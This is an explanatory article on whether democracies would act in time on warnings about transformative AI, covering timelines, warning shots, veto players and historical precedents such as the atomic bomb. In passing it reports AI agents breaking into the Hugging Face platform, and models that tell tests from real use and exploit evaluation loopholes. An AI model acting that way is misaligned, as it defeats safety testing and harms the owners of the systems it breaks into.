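# Whether democratic governments would respond in time to warnings about transformative AI

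## What it would mean for a government to respond in time

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), independent researchers and some public officials have warned that AI may soon become powerful enough to transform or endanger society. Whether democratic governments would act on such warnings early enough to help depends partly on the technology and partly on how quickly they can take in bad news, agree on a measure and carry it out.

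Suppose an AI developer tells a government that in about a year its systems will be able to find and exploit flaws in the software of power grids and hospitals faster than engineers can repair them. Officials cannot repeat most of the tests behind the claim. They know the developer profits from looking powerful and might gain from rules its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. A year is very little time to write a law if the claim is true, but if it is exaggerated, the government may hold back a useful industry needlessly.

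Some real warnings have given governments a rough deadline. In *The case for targeted regulation*, published in autumn 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, urged governments to act within eighteen months. It said that a year earlier it had expected real risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons within two to three years. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI since, briefed members of Congress behind closed doors. Asked how long they had, he answered "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026).

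### What the warnings are about

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, chose the term to classify AI by its effects rather than its likeness to a human mind. A system that only sped up science could qualify. A system could also qualify if it did the work of most full-time jobs that existed in 2016, unaided and at similar cost.

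Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Some definitions are stricter. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), requires human-level performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines it as performance above the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Two forecasters can therefore name different years for AGI while expecting much the same course of events. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work.

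A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, and a careful one spreads probability over many dates. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, gave about a 50% chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster, sees that automation as the companies' route to superintelligence. An official who remembers only "2028" misses the roughly even chance that automation takes longer.

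### Three kinds of warning

A warning is information that a serious danger may be coming, given while there is still time to act. The earliest warnings are usually statements by experts, such as Hinton's. They can come years before the danger, but outsiders have few ways to check them except to wait.

Governments have more to examine when a capability has been measured. Anthropic's 2024 appeal cited scores on SWE-bench, a test of real-world coding problems, that had risen from 1.96% to 49% in a year. By 2026 the company had more direct evidence of the danger. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Anthropic published, says the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The cyber part of Anthropic's earlier forecast therefore looks roughly right, though the evidence is the company's own. Even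 a sound measurement shows only what a model can do, so someone still has to infer how attackers will use it and how well defenders will cope.

The remaining kind is an incident, such as the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026. A warning shot is an incident that does limited harm and shows that a larger danger is real, though usage varies here too. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) records one definition that requires a global catastrophe, and a related term, "fire alarm", for an event after which everyone knows that everyone else thinks action is due. People sometimes use "warning shot" only for incidents that changed minds. Under that usage, governments respond to warning shots by definition, and the term excludes the interesting cases, where an incident revealed a danger and nobody acted.

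Incidents move governments because they change what advocates are asking for. *Preparing for a warning shot* describes how a request to act on a possible future becomes a request to respond to a failure that has already occurred. But waiting for an incident delays action. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

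A government that plans to wait for an incident also depends on getting a suitable one. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, written by advocates of an immediate halt to more general AI, lists what an effective incident would need. It must come early enough, be sudden and vivid, surprise people, be traceable to AI and turn people against further AI development, and a worked-out policy must be ready. The essay finds it quite plausible that no incident will produce an adequate response. But by requiring a backlash against AI development, it assumes that the right response is the policy it favours. A government that responded to an AI-assisted attack on its water supply by securing the water supply would fail that test, even though its response might be sensible.

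### Four kinds of response

A voluntary agreement is the quickest measure to reach because it needs only the signatories' consent. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump that relied largely on voluntary steps, including internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A company can usually drop such a promise later without breaking the law.

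An executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, but it must rest on powers granted by the Constitution or existing statutes, and the next president can revoke it. A statute binds companies whether they agree or not, and courts can enforce it, but a legislature has to pass it first.

International agreements matter because a developer or a danger may be outside a government's reach. They range from non-binding declarations to treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. The newsletter The Option Space says the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 opened a policy window, a short period when attention, a ready proposal and political support coincide. Several countries set up AI safety institutes, but Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park produced only non-binding declarations.

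### From warning to effect

Five stages separate a warning from its effect: officials receive the warning, they believe it, it reaches the agenda, they decide on a measure, and they carry the measure out. In Washington in 2026, legislators had plainly received the warnings, and by September the subject was on their agenda, as Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). It got there even though President Trump did not appear to believe the warnings. Asked that month whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction, he said that he had none and that his worry was failing to "win AI", as Sanger and Volz wrote in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*. They add that many computer scientists also consider the warnings overinflated.

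The response lag is the time from a warning to a measure in force. It has three parts: recognition (the first three stages), decision and implementation. The lead time is the time from the warning to the point after which the measure no longer helps. A government responds in time if

recognition + decision + implementation < lead time

and if the measure addresses the danger.

In December 2026 three members of the House of Representatives published a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the commerce secretary to block dangerous models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the lead time is Hinton's "maybe a year", those other measures would have been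 late even if Congress had passed them on the day he spoke, while the emergency power would be in time if Congress granted it by September 2027. If the lead time is five years, there is time for both.

Nobody knows the lead time, so a government can at best estimate the probability that it exceeds the lag. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, the main provisions would take effect around the end of 2028, the date by which Kokotajlo gives even odds of automated AI research. If that automation is the point of no return, which is open to dispute, his estimate implies about an even chance that the law would take effect in time.

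Governments can shorten the lag by deciding in advance, through if-then rules that take effect once a model passes a stated threshold. They can also lengthen the lead time by slowing the technology. For example, the SAFE draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US body that tests the most capable models, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow.

Some delays are hard to shorten because they are set by procedure. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US medicines regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests this may have been because of a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice. The paper argues more broadly that AI could speed up research far more than deliberation. By its calculation, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if the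 events of the twentieth century had happened ten times faster.

### How a government can fail

The obvious failure is to act too late, which can also lead to bad law. Anthropic argued in 2024 that delay might result in "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that hampers progress and does little to prevent harm.

A government can also act on a false alarm. It would then lose some of the technology's benefits, and in Trump's view the United States could also lose its lead over China. False alarms are hard to identify, even afterwards. If a government restricts a type of model and no disaster follows, the restriction may have worked or the danger may never have existed. Acting on an alarm that proves false can still have been reasonable. If officials rightly put a danger at one in ten, nothing will happen nine times out of ten, but a precaution with few drawbacks may still have been worth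 taking. It is fairer to judge the decision by what officials knew at the time and what the measure sacrificed.

A government can also act promptly but adopt an ineffective measure. Critics of the September accord fear this has happened because it leaves so much to the companies. A voluntary measure can still have substance. By December, the White House had given the developers until the end of the month to hire outside auditors. Whether that reduces any danger depends on what the auditors may inspect and what happens when they find a fault. A statute can also be ineffective if it requires only paperwork.

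### The institutions that decide

In the United States, the House and the Senate must both pass the same text. A bill normally goes first to a committee, whose chair can leave it there. The House passes bills by simple majority, as KIOS's *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (2026) explains. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate before a simple majority can pass them. The Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in the Congress that begins in January 2027, according to The New Republic's *Why I’m Nervous as Hell*, so they will need at least four Republican votes to reach 60.

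A simple majority of senators could abolish the 60-vote rule, as Mason, Slattery and Morgan noted in *Senate Republicans brush off Trump’s push to end filibuster* (2025). The president could still veto the bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers, as RedState's *Thune Begs in Humiliating Fashion After Schumer Makes Devastating Announcement* (2026) also points out. With every senator voting, the Democrats would need eleven Republicans to override a veto in the Senate. A veto point is any place where one person or body can stop a measure.

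US states can pass their own AI laws unless a federal rule preempts, or overrides, them. AI developers have an interest in how far preemption reaches. Anthropic, one such developer, proposed in its Advanced AI Framework (2026) that preemption stay narrow and that states keep full authority where no strong federal law exists.

In the European Union, the Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must then agree on one text. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, but often takes effect in stages over several years. In the United Kingdom, the government controls most of the House of Commons timetable and usually has a majority there. It can pass an urgent bill in days, and bills it does not want seldom get enough time to become law. The British lag therefore depends heavily on whether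 ministers are convinced, whereas a convinced American president still needs Congress to pass a law.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No AI system has yet changed society on the scale of the industrial revolution, so nobody can observe whether governments responded to one in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open research questions how a warning shot can lead to useful change. The available evidence covers only parts of the problem. Developers' forecasts and market prices help estimate how much lead time governments would have. Surveys of officials and voters help show whether people believe the warnings and whether the issue reaches the political agenda. Political theory offers reasons why leaders postpone painful measures or stop postponing them. Measured delays and the record of AI policy since 2023 show how long governments have taken to make and implement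 decisions, though for systems weaker than those the warnings describe.

We know the outcomes of earlier warnings about other dangers, such as nuclear accidents or the thinning ozone layer, but how well they apply to AI is disputed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on the histories of tobacco, oil and the internet, while cautioning that no two cases of technological change are entirely parallel. The essay *Warning shots* argues that most such comparisons are misleading. Politicians could usually wait for a disaster without risking their own lives, it says, whereas advanced AI might kill them too, so nuclear weapons are the better precedent. That argument applies only to politicians who believe the danger is real, and in September 2026 the American president said he did not believe this.

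Crisis exercises are the closest thing to a direct test, since they present officials or experts with an imagined AI emergency and record what they choose. But the participants know that no one will lose an election or a company because of their decisions.

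## Theories of why democracies act late, and why they may still act

Most theories of why governments act late are decades older than the warnings about AI. Some scholars blame the difficulty of recognising a true warning. Others blame the incentives of politicians who already believe the warning, or the number of people who must agree to a measure. The same literature explains why governments that have left a policy unchanged for years sometimes change it within months.

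### Warnings lost among false ones

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 surprised the United States even though American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. Roberta Wohlstetter explained how this could happen in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called evidence that points to a particular danger a signal, and the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it noise. American officials had signals of the attack, but they had far more noise, and they could not tell the two apart until the bombs fell. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), from the research institute where she worked, summarizes her theory the same way.

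The economist Thomas Schelling's foreword to the book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), added human failings to the list. Officials procrastinate, disagree among themselves, or assume somebody else is taking care of the problem. They also wait until they are certain the moment to act has come, which Schelling thought was usually too late.

Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that better analysis would not cure intelligence failures, because noise is only part of the problem. Evidence about an enemy's plans is ambiguous, so competent analysts will disagree. Leaders have little time and firm opinions, and they often dismiss correct estimates. He concluded that failures will recur however a government arranges its agencies. Reforms meant to prevent one kind of error tend to encourage another, as two cases in his notes show. Before the Arab-Israeli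 war of October 1973, officials disregarded fresh signs of attack because finished assessments made war look unlikely. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, a US Senate committee found that decision-makers relied too much on the latest raw reports and too little on refined analysis. A rule telling officials which kind of evidence to trust would have failed in one case or the other. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, describes a paradox in which accurate signals are always present before a major failure, yet major failures are still inevitable.

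George and Holl (1997) argue in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* that leaders may have good information about a coming war and still do nothing, because accepting the warning would force them to make a difficult decision. Later work on conflict prevention supports this. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Warning Without Response*, for example, finds that even robust early warning systems rarely lead to timely political action.

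Some researchers are less inclined to blame leaders. Christoph Meyer, who led a large European study of warnings about war, thinks earlier writers may have overrated the warnings. In King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?*, he asks whether those writers underestimated how hard it is for officials to know whom to believe. Hindsight encourages that mistake, because historians look for the memo that proved right and seldom count the others officials received that week.

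Officials can be right that most warnings are false, even when most real dangers do set off a warning. Suppose a real danger arises in 5% of years, and a warning sounds in 80% of the dangerous years and 20% of the safe ones. Over 1,000 years, the 50 dangerous years would produce 40 warnings and the 950 safe years would produce 190. Only 40 of the 230 warnings, or about 17%, would be correct.

The official may still have reason to act on a warning, because it raises the probability of danger from 5% to 17%. In a year without a warning, the probability is about 1.3%. At 17%, a precaution that would completely prevent the harm is worth taking if the harm would cost more than about six times as much as the precaution. If the precaution would prevent only half the harm, the harm would have to cost more than about twelve times as much.

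Officials could also insist on stronger evidence. Suppose this cuts false warnings to 5% of safe years but catches only half of the true dangers. The table shows each policy's gain over never acting, assuming the precaution costs $10 billion each time and works perfectly.

| Policy | Times the government acts in 1,000 years | Net gain if each danger would cost $100 billion | Net gain if each danger would cost $1 trillion |
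|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every warning | 230 | $1.7 trillion | $37.7 trillion |
| Act only on stronger evidence | about 73 | about $1.8 trillion | about $24.3 trillion |
| Take the precaution every year | 1,000 | a loss of $5 trillion | $40 trillion |

The official who demands stronger evidence does slightly better against the smaller danger, but against the larger one that policy is the worst of the three, and the best is to keep the precaution in place permanently. How much proof a government should ask for therefore depends on how much it stands to lose. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which models the choice facing an analyst before Pearl Harbor, adds that whether to raise an alert should also depend on how quickly the crisis is moving.

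The example leaves out how false alarms damage the credibility of the people who raise them. With these numbers, there is a 38% chance that five warnings in a row will all be false, and five warnings take about 22 years to arrive, which is most of an official's career. Betts reports that Israel's commanders thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than they did in October. After May passed quietly, David Elazar, the chief of staff, complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and in October, when he was right, he could not persuade his colleagues. A successful warning can also discredit the analyst who gave it, because if the attacker calls off his plans after losing surprise, the prediction looks mistaken.

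A forecaster who always offers reassurance can be right almost every year and still be useless as a source of warning. Betts repeats a story about a man who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and boasted that he had been wrong only twice, about the two world wars.

The numbers for AI are unknown, and the example assumes that each year is a fresh draw with the same odds, which fits AI badly because AI systems are becoming more capable. Officials can learn little about a later, stronger system from a false alarm about a weak one. They can learn something about the judgement of whoever raised the alarm, and they are entitled to take that into account, particularly when the companies issuing the warnings also sell the product.

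### Evidence that arrives too late

David Collingridge described a different obstacle in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government could easily change its course but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, adding that AI moves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly.

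Because governments will often be wrong about a young technology, Collingridge advised them to prefer decisions that are easy to correct and to watch for signs of error. On this view, the best early measures for AI would be easy to reverse, such as duties to report test results or rules that lapse unless the legislature renews them.

Waiting has a real value, because a government that waits may find that it need not act at all. A simple model shows when that value runs out. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the cost of the precaution and *L* the loss if the danger strikes. Suppose that a year's wait will settle whether the danger is real, but that if it is real there is a probability *q* that the year's delay makes the precaution useless. Acting now is cheaper if

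C < p × [q × L + (1 − q) × C]

The right-hand side is the expected cost of waiting. If the danger is real, the government either suffers the loss or pays for the precaution a year later. If it is not, the government pays nothing.

Suppose a danger has a one in ten chance of being real. If delay does no damage (*q* = 0), waiting is always better, however terrible the danger. If there is a 10% chance that delay would make the precaution fail, the government should act now only when the loss would be more than 91 times the cost of the precaution. If that chance is 50%, the threshold falls to 19 times the cost. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about whether to act this year, because they differ over whether next year will be too late.

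Both regulation and inaction can cause irreversible harm. Inaction can let a species go extinct, but regulation can drive an industry abroad for good. A rule that creates a powerful agency or protects the largest companies may also be nearly impossible to repeal. Critics of early AI regulation can fairly include these lasting harms in *C*.

The model overstates the value of waiting in one respect, because it assumes that evidence improves with time. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testing could miss a dangerous capability. A government that waits a year for clear results might get less reliable ones. Bengio and colleagues also report that several developers acted without proof in 2025, releasing models with extra safeguards because tests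 could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. But a company can add a safeguard to its own product far more easily than a legislature can impose one on an industry.

### Costs now, benefits later

A politician who believes a warning may still have reasons to leave the response to a successor, a problem Alan Jacobs examined in *Governing for the Long Term* (2011). Measures that protect the future impose burdens immediately, and the people who bear them notice. The benefits are less certain and arrive only after further elections, and many of the people who will benefit do not know it. A politician who wants to stay in office can therefore be expected to do too little to protect the future.

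Jacobs compared pension policy in Britain, Germany, the United States and Canada to learn why politicians sometimes invest in the long term anyway. He concluded that they did so when they felt electorally safe, were confident that the sacrifice would bring later benefits, and had institutions that allowed them to overcome the groups that would bear the cost. The second condition is the hardest to meet for AI. An actuary can estimate what higher contributions will do for a pension fund in thirty years, but nobody can make a comparable estimate of the harm an AI licensing scheme would prevent.

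Short timelines also change the argument. An incumbent can safely ignore a danger thirty years off, but if Kokotajlo is right to give even odds of automated AI research by the end of 2028, the consequences could begin while today's leaders are still in office. Self-interest would then favour action, but only if they believe the forecast. With AI, disbelief may therefore be a bigger obstacle than impatience.

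Even voters who care about the future may punish prevention. Sean Gailmard and John Patty showed how in *Preventing Prevention* (2019), using a formal model of elections. The politician in the model knows more than the voters about whether a preventive measure is needed, and some politicians would spend on prevention to reward favoured interests. Voters cannot easily tell an honest precaution from a favour. After a disaster they can see for themselves that people need help. It is then reasonable for them to be suspicious of prevention and to reward relief, and an honest politician who foresees this will hold back. (Evidence on how voters treat disaster spending in practice belongs with the earlier warnings in other fields.)

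AI rules invite this suspicion because the developers asking for regulation may also gain from it. In the model, an honest politician has less to fear if someone voters trust can check whether the precaution is necessary. Independent government testers such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) could do this, but only if the public has heard of them and believes they are independent.

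### Why veto points favour the law as it stands

Even if a majority of politicians want to act, they may not be able to change the law. George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that the outcome depends on every person or body whose agreement is required, which he called veto players. Each accepts a proposal only if it prefers the proposal to the existing law. The more veto players there are, and the further apart their views, the fewer proposals all of them will accept. Large changes therefore become rare, even when there are good reasons for them.

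For example, suppose AI laws are rated from 0 (no rules) to 10 (strict licensing), and the present law is at 2. The House of Representatives wants 7, the president wants 5, and the senator who would supply the sixtieth vote to end debate wants 3.5. Each prefers whichever option is closer to its own position. The senator is 1.5 points from the present law, so she will reject anything stricter than 5, and the House cannot get what it wants. If she preferred the present law, no change could pass, even with the House and the president in favour.

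If an incident changes her mind so that she wants 6, she would accept anything up to 10. The president then becomes the obstacle, since he will not go beyond 8. A warning shot that persuades most of the country may achieve little if it fails to persuade the player nearest to the status quo. Persuading that one player can unblock a bill that has been stuck for years.

Veto points block wise laws, but they also block ill-considered ones and protect laws that have already passed. If one leader can impose AI rules overnight, a successor can abolish them just as quickly.

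Chatham House, the London policy institute, studied three past crises for lessons about a future AI crisis and found that authority tends to concentrate for a time, allowing some officials to bypass veto points. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve used extraordinary powers to steady the markets. Decisions can come quickly when people accept that authority as legitimate, but the response fragments or stalls when they contest it. Emergency powers are also limited in scope, so a finance ministry's authority to rescue banks would not let it inspect an AI laboratory.

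### Why change comes in bursts

Reform does happen, often a good deal of it at once, although the arguments so far imply there would be almost none. John Kingdon offered an explanation in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He described three mostly separate streams: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have been refining, and political moods and majorities. A policy window opens when the three meet. Advocates with a proposal ready can then attach it to a current problem, but they must act quickly.

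Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe a similar pattern over longer periods in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Small groups of specialists and interested parties run most policies out of public view, and the policies change little. When the public image of an issue shifts, new people take it up, often in committees or agencies that had not dealt with it before, and the old arrangement can collapse quickly. This happened to nuclear power in America, which had once been seen as a symbol of progress. If policy moves this way, years of inaction on AI are poor evidence that inaction will continue. But the theory does not predict when change will come, so it gives little reason to expect that governments will act in time.

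In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied shocks he called "focusing events". These are sudden, fairly rare events that are harmful, or could do great harm, and that the public and officials learn of at almost the same time. He found that they push an issue up the agenda, but that their effect depends on whether an organised community of experts and advocates is ready to use them.

Chatham House reaches much the same conclusion about preparation, finding that crises speed up the use of existing laws and institutions but rarely create them from nothing. After the financial crisis, governments agreed on what had gone wrong and had central banks and finance ministries that could act, and far-reaching banking reforms followed. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, led Britain to centralise its response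 to cyber crises, but it produced little international regulation because no international body had jurisdiction. COVID-19 was far deadlier than either, but governments disputed its origin, experts became political targets, and the world gained few lasting arrangements for handling the next such threat.

The institute concludes from these cases that an event is likely to produce lasting reform when the harm is undeniable and falls on all the major powers alike, and when it occurs in a field with respected experts and some existing means of coordination. A simultaneous failure of banks would qualify, whereas an AI accident that each great power blamed on the other would look more like COVID-19. The comparison counts against the idea that a bigger disaster brings a better response. However, three cases chosen for their differences cannot establish a general law, and the institute acknowledges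 that people still dispute how well the response to the financial crisis worked.

### Whether AI will give a warning shot that people accept

All this matters more if AI causes a focusing event before the danger becomes unmanageable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that it will not. The institute announced the essay in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

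Yudkowsky began with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill out a questionnaire in a room, then let in smoke. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reported it only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reported it, even when it made them cough. Yudkowsky thinks people keep still because they fear looking foolish and because everyone else's calm reassures them. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that the others have heard it too, so people can leave without embarrassment.

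He thought that every sign short of AGI itself would be open to dispute, so no sign would make it socially safe for everyone to act. Whenever a machine does something impressive, people can say that the task was easier than it looked. When Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned mostly that a machine could play chess without general intelligence. He judged that the Go program AlphaGo relied on more general methods, but even after its success, nobody could prove how many years away AGI was.

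Experts may not help much either. According to Yudkowsky, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky chose these examples, and he concedes that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. He argues that being far from a breakthrough can feel the same as being close, even to those doing the work.

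He also cited a survey in which one group of AI researchers estimated that all occupations would be fully automated in 121 years, while another group, asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, said 44 years. He took the gap as a sign that the researchers were not really forecasting. A more ordinary explanation, suggested by a reader in the comments below the essay, is that the first group had just estimated dates for a series of increasingly hard jobs and may have pushed the last date back to keep their answers consistent.

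Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021). She doubted that embarrassment explains as much as Yudkowsky claimed, since people in a group may also take others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. More importantly, groups deal with many dangers that never come with an alarm. People can gradually break a silence by stating their concern openly, publishing surveys of expert opinion, or agreeing on what they will do if certain things happen. On her view, a society can still respond to a danger without a single alarm.

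Events since 2017 support Grace on one point. Scientists can now say in public that AI might destroy humanity without being thought odd, and by September 2026 a Nobel laureate had said as much to members of Congress. Yudkowsky had expected talk of AGI to become more respectable, but he also predicted that experts would go on disagreeing to the end. So far they have, and many well-informed people still think the alarm is false.

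Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, was more confident of getting a warning. He proposed in 2020 that certain achievements, such as fully self-driving cars, would serve as early warnings, or "canaries". *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this works only if there is ample time between these achievements and the arrival of AGI. Even a perfectly reliable warning would come too late if governments needed more time to respond than it gave them.

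Small incidents may also make people less alert to danger. If nothing terrible follows an incident, people take that as evidence of safety, and the next one has to be worse to attract the same notice. Diane Vaughan documented this pattern in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rocket's seals on earlier flights, but because each shuttle returned, they gradually began to treat the damage as acceptable.

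A near miss is partly good news if a safeguard worked as intended, but it is a warning if only luck kept it from being worse. WannaCry was closer to luck, since an independent researcher halted it on the first evening by buying a domain name. Industries such as aviation have used small failures to become safer, because investigators establish the cause of each one and regulators can order repairs. Without similar investigations and powers, the public could just as easily learn to dismiss a run of AI incidents. The federal response to several incidents in the summer of 2026 offers a test of the theory.

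Even a warning shot that everyone notices may push a government the wrong way. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, Americans were alarmed and concluded that they should speed up their own work. Within a year, Congress funded more science education. Similarly, an AI incident that seemed to reveal a foreign lead could prompt a government to respond quickly by removing restrictions on its own developers.

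### The hopeful case

The best-known account of how democracies survive acting late is *The Confidence Trap* (2013), by the political theorist David Runciman. He studied how they handled crises from the First World War to the financial crash of 2008. Runciman found that democracies were bad at seeing trouble coming and often looked weaker than their rivals, but recovered because they could admit failure, change leaders and try something else. An autocrat who has staked his authority on a policy finds that harder. If he is right, democratic responses normally begin with slow recognition, which is little help in predicting how they will end.

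Runciman also meant this as a warning. The trap in his title is that people who know democracy has always muddled through expect it to do so again, and so let problems grow. Each recovery weakens the fear that might have prevented the next crisis, and nothing guarantees that the next one will be small enough for democracies to survive.

According to *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, considers the underlying risk to humanity from AI fairly high but thinks that the higher it gets, the more likely people are to rally against it. The danger would limit itself in this way only if people could see the risk rising, worked harder to reduce it as it rose, and succeeded before the harm was done.

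The website accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and it disputes the second of these steps. People in the AI industry tell its authors that regulation will fix the problem, while policymakers in Washington tend to think the companies have it under control. Each side is waiting for the other, which matches Schelling's complaint that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of the problem. An AI policy adviser told them that, as of June 2025, most of Congress did not seem to believe the companies' statements that they were building superintelligence.

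That observation was out of date by September 2026, when Congress was paying far more attention, as the earlier account of the warnings showed. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on the same website, quotes American politicians of both parties, several from the summer of 2025, who describe superintelligence as an existential threat or worry that the winner of the AI race will be the first to lose control. These remarks show that the officials had heard the warning, but not what they would give up to act on it. One of them invoked Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, while objecting to a ten-year ban on state AI laws, so the remark may owe as much to a belief in states' rights as to a fear of machines. Still, members of a coalition don't need to share a motive, and people who fear AI may get more laws passed if they can win support from people with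 other causes.

Speed is a greater problem for Pichai's argument, because the public could rally as Pichai expects and still be too late. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable because the heating responds faster than the room's temperature changes. If some measure of danger doubles every year, and a law takes 18 months to come into force after people rally, the danger will have grown nearly threefold by then, which might be tolerable. If it doubles every four months, it will have grown about 23-fold.

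Democracies have usually had the chance to correct their mistakes after suffering from them. People who expect AI to spread gradually, with harmful but survivable failures, have good reason to think this will happen again. That reasoning does not hold for people who expect a sudden loss of control, because the first serious mistake might leave nobody able to correct it.

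## How governments handled earlier warnings in other fields

Four earlier warnings, about the atomic bomb, the ozone layer, the year-2000 computer problem and COVID-19, are documented well enough to show how long governments took to respond. In the table, the main measure is the first government action roughly on the scale of the danger. Choosing that action takes some judgement, so the intervals are approximate.

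| Warning | Early step | Main measure | Time from warning to main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's letter about an atomic bomb, 2 August 1939 | A US advisory committee meets, 21 October 1939 | The US Army takes over the bomb programme, August 1942 | 3 years |
| Scientific paper on the ozone layer, June 1974 | The US bans most sprays that harm ozone, 1978 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years |
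| Magazine article on the year-2000 problem, September 1993 | Congress holds a hearing, April 1996 | President Clinton orders federal agencies to prepare, February 1998 | 4 years 5 months |
| The World Health Organization declares a COVID-19 emergency, 30 January 2020 | The US restricts entry from China, 31 January | Most rich democracies close schools and cancel public events, mid-March | About 6 weeks |

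### The atomic bomb

In January 1939 two German chemists published evidence that they had split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany would use the discovery to make a bomb. He asked physicists abroad to keep their results secret, but a French team published anyway. That summer Szilard drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. In it, Einstein warned that a single bomb might destroy a whole port and asked the government to work with physicists and help them find funding. The economist Alexander Sachs delivered the letter to Roosevelt ten weeks after Einstein signed it, by which time war had broken out in Europe.

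Roosevelt set up a committee that met within days of his receiving Einstein's letter about a possible atomic bomb, but the government provided only $6,000 for its first experiments. Physicists could not yet show that a bomb was practical, and Einstein had written that it might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry.

Better evidence that an atomic bomb was possible came from Britain in March 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a small sphere of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, could explode with the force of thousands of tons of TNT. A British committee spent a year checking the idea and concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. When the physicist Mark Oliphant visited Washington that August, he learned that the American committee's chairman had locked the British reports in his safe. In October 1941 Roosevelt approved a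 much larger effort, which eventually employed nearly 130,000 people.

Most of the delay before the United States decided to build an atomic bomb came from the government's slowness to recognize the importance of the warning. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt put the subject on the agenda, but the government was persuaded to spend serious money only by a calculation that other physicists could check and that came from Britain, a country the Americans trusted.

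The Americans tested their first bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. The American response was in time only because Germany, which had not even built a working reactor, was slower. If Germany had pursued a bomb as hard as the United States later did, the two years lost after Einstein's letter could have been disastrous. The American effort also produced the weapon that Szilard had feared, and in July 1945 he and about 70 colleagues petitioned against using it on Japan without first offering terms. The petition did not reach President Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

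### The ozone layer

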